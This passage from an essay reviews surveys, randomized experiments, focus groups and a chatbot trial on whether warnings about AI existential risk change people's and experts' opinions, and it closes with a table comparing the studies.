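Karl von Wendt, who worries about AI, had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, and in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* he tries to work out what went wrong. He thinks Mitchell had an advantage because her points, such as that people have always feared new technology, were familiar to everyone, while the replies required some background. A commenter who watched the debate thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points, but he moved a little towards Bengio's view because he had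 already known and agreed with everything the other side said. A shift in votes may therefore show which side told the audience something new rather than which side argued better.

### Experiments with a control group

A study with a control group can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of answering the same question twice. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the most relevant one, a master's project at Oxford. Its author randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was frightening, one focused on promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

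The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated existential risk from AI 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for regulating AI through a federal agency. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, apparently because its readers were more convinced that regulation would work, though the difference could be chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which limited its effect. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm predictions, and that the results may depend on how well she wrote each article, since she used only one of each kind. But because participants were assigned at random, we can be almost certain that the articles raised concern, at least for a few minutes. The much larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support the same conclusion.

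In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 Americans different sets of readings. Ninety-seven of them read the "Doomsday" set, which contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The researchers calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't.

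The result was inconclusive on loss of control of AI, the subject closest to the control argument. One statement people judged was that humans might be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The researchers used different statements before and after the reading, always in the same order, which may have hidden a change of opinion. They asked the same question about society both times, so that result is easier to trust. Pessimistic reading may therefore worsen people's general view of AI without persuading them that machines could escape control.

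Hou and colleagues mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person affects readers, and found that it hardly does. People who read about how models "think" were no more worried about losing control of AI than people who read about the models' "mechanisms". Campaigners who hope to overcome the objection that machines have no minds probably won't do it by changing the words they use to describe AI.

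Experts are harder to persuade. The passages in Field's survey hardly changed their views, and some experts wrote down their objections. "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," one wrote, and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. These objections are to particular evidence, so more warnings of the same kind wouldn't answer them.

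### Experts' warnings and real events

Expert opinion did poorly in the AI Impacts polls, and a later set of focus groups gives that result some support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they listened. In July 2026, the firm told them to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

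In August Engagious replaced the three executives in its script with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. It reports that many were horrified, and that dangers which had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The firm gives no figures, and it also changed other parts of the script, such as openly admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, so the comparison can't show how much the break-in contributed. But the reaction is consistent with that of Field's experts, who complained that they wanted evidence. It is also encouraging for anyone who thinks people should believe things for good reasons, since an actual event is better evidence than an executive's opinion.

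Noah Wilson's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, makes it less certain that citing expert opinion is a weak way to persuade people. One hundred people each read one of four short texts and said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. A story about people gradually losing control raised concern the most, the text about experts' views came second, and the text closest to steps 2 and 3, on machines that take goals literally and seek resources, came last. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

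Overall, 79% of participants said they were more concerned, after spending an average of about three minutes on the whole survey. That share is high, but the question was lopsided because it offered three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned". Twenty participants were also Wilson's friends and relatives. Asking people whether a text changed their opinion is much weaker evidence than measuring their opinion before and after, because people may say yes to be polite.

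### A chatbot that answers objections

Mikhail Samin built a chatbot that, unlike a fixed text, could reply to people's objections, and invited people to tell it why they thought AI was unlikely to kill everyone. Users gave it 24 ratings, with a median of 5. Samin said most of the zeros came from people who were already convinced, one of whom had said so in a comment. A zero could mean either that the chatbot had failed or that the user already agreed with it. The ratings also don't show whether anyone changed their mind, because users didn't estimate the risk before and after the conversation.

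One user told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and ought to stop. The chatbot kept trying to persuade him that all six were loaded. Another reader wondered whether it would be just as good at convincing people that AI is no great risk. If so, its successes would be better evidence that chatbots are persuasive than that the argument is sound.

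Research on conspiracy theories offers a better design. In 2024 Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported that conversations with an AI reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect remained two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeats the experiment with variations. Some participants discuss an unrelated subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs, because people selected for a strong belief tend to give a milder answer when asked again, whatever happens in between. Others receive a single message instead of a conversation, which tests whether the back-and-forth makes a difference. Samin could use both comparisons and question participants again after two months.

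### Resistance or unsettled opinion

The table compares the studies that reported figures. Only the results for Johanna and for Hoes and Gilardi are comparisons with a control group.

| Study | People | Control group | Heard both sides | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first poll | 40 | None reported | Yes | None | 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it |
| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | Some read about music | No | None | 20% went up, 15% went down |
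| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | 500 | None | No | None | Average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | 350 | None | No | None | Average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points |
| Munk Debates | Not reported | None | Yes | Only the late vote by email | Agreement fell from 67% to 64% |
| Wilson | 100 | None | No | None | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Johanna | 1,200 | Yes | No | None reported | Highest risk rating: 9% after the frightening article, 2% without |
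| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Yes | No | None reported | People took extinction more seriously |
| Field | 111 experts | Yes | No | None | No clear change |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | None | Partly | None | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Not used for this result | No | None | Worse view of AI's effect on society, unclear on loss of control |
| Samin's chatbot | 24 ratings | None | Users raised objections | None | Median rating of 5 |

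One-sided warnings raised concern in almost every study of the general public. Concern fell when people heard a full case for the other side, in the first AI Impacts poll and the Munk debate. Both results are weak, but together they are a reason to doubt that the effects of one-sided warnings would persist after an everyday argument.

None of this looks like strong resistance. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many Americans, when asked the same policy question every two years, changed their answers with no pattern. He concluded that they had no real opinion and were making up an answer each time. Much of the public may have no real opinion on AI takeover either, since their estimates depend on whether they answer with a slider or a button, and some change their minds after reading about music.

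In AI Impacts' main poll, 65% of people gave the same answer twice, as did 61% of the matched group at Harvard. Their opinions may be settled, or they may have remembered what they said a few minutes earlier and wanted to be consistent. Asking them again a month later would help distinguish these explanations and show whether people who changed their answers kept the new ones. The best version of the study would randomly assign people to read the argument alone, the argument with objections, the argument with objections and replies, or an unrelated text.

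A higher estimate of the risk would not necessarily lead anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction came last when people chose the most compelling message, although similar messages raise people's estimates.

Most of these studies don't report separate results for people who firmly reject the danger, who are the hardest to persuade. Johanna's experiment gives the best indication of how they respond. Readers of the frightening article were only a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk "extremely low". Because she assigned people at random, about two thirds of those who would otherwise have given this lowest rating must have chosen a higher one after reading a single article. Some may have moved only from 1 to 2, and nobody knows whether the change lasted even a week.
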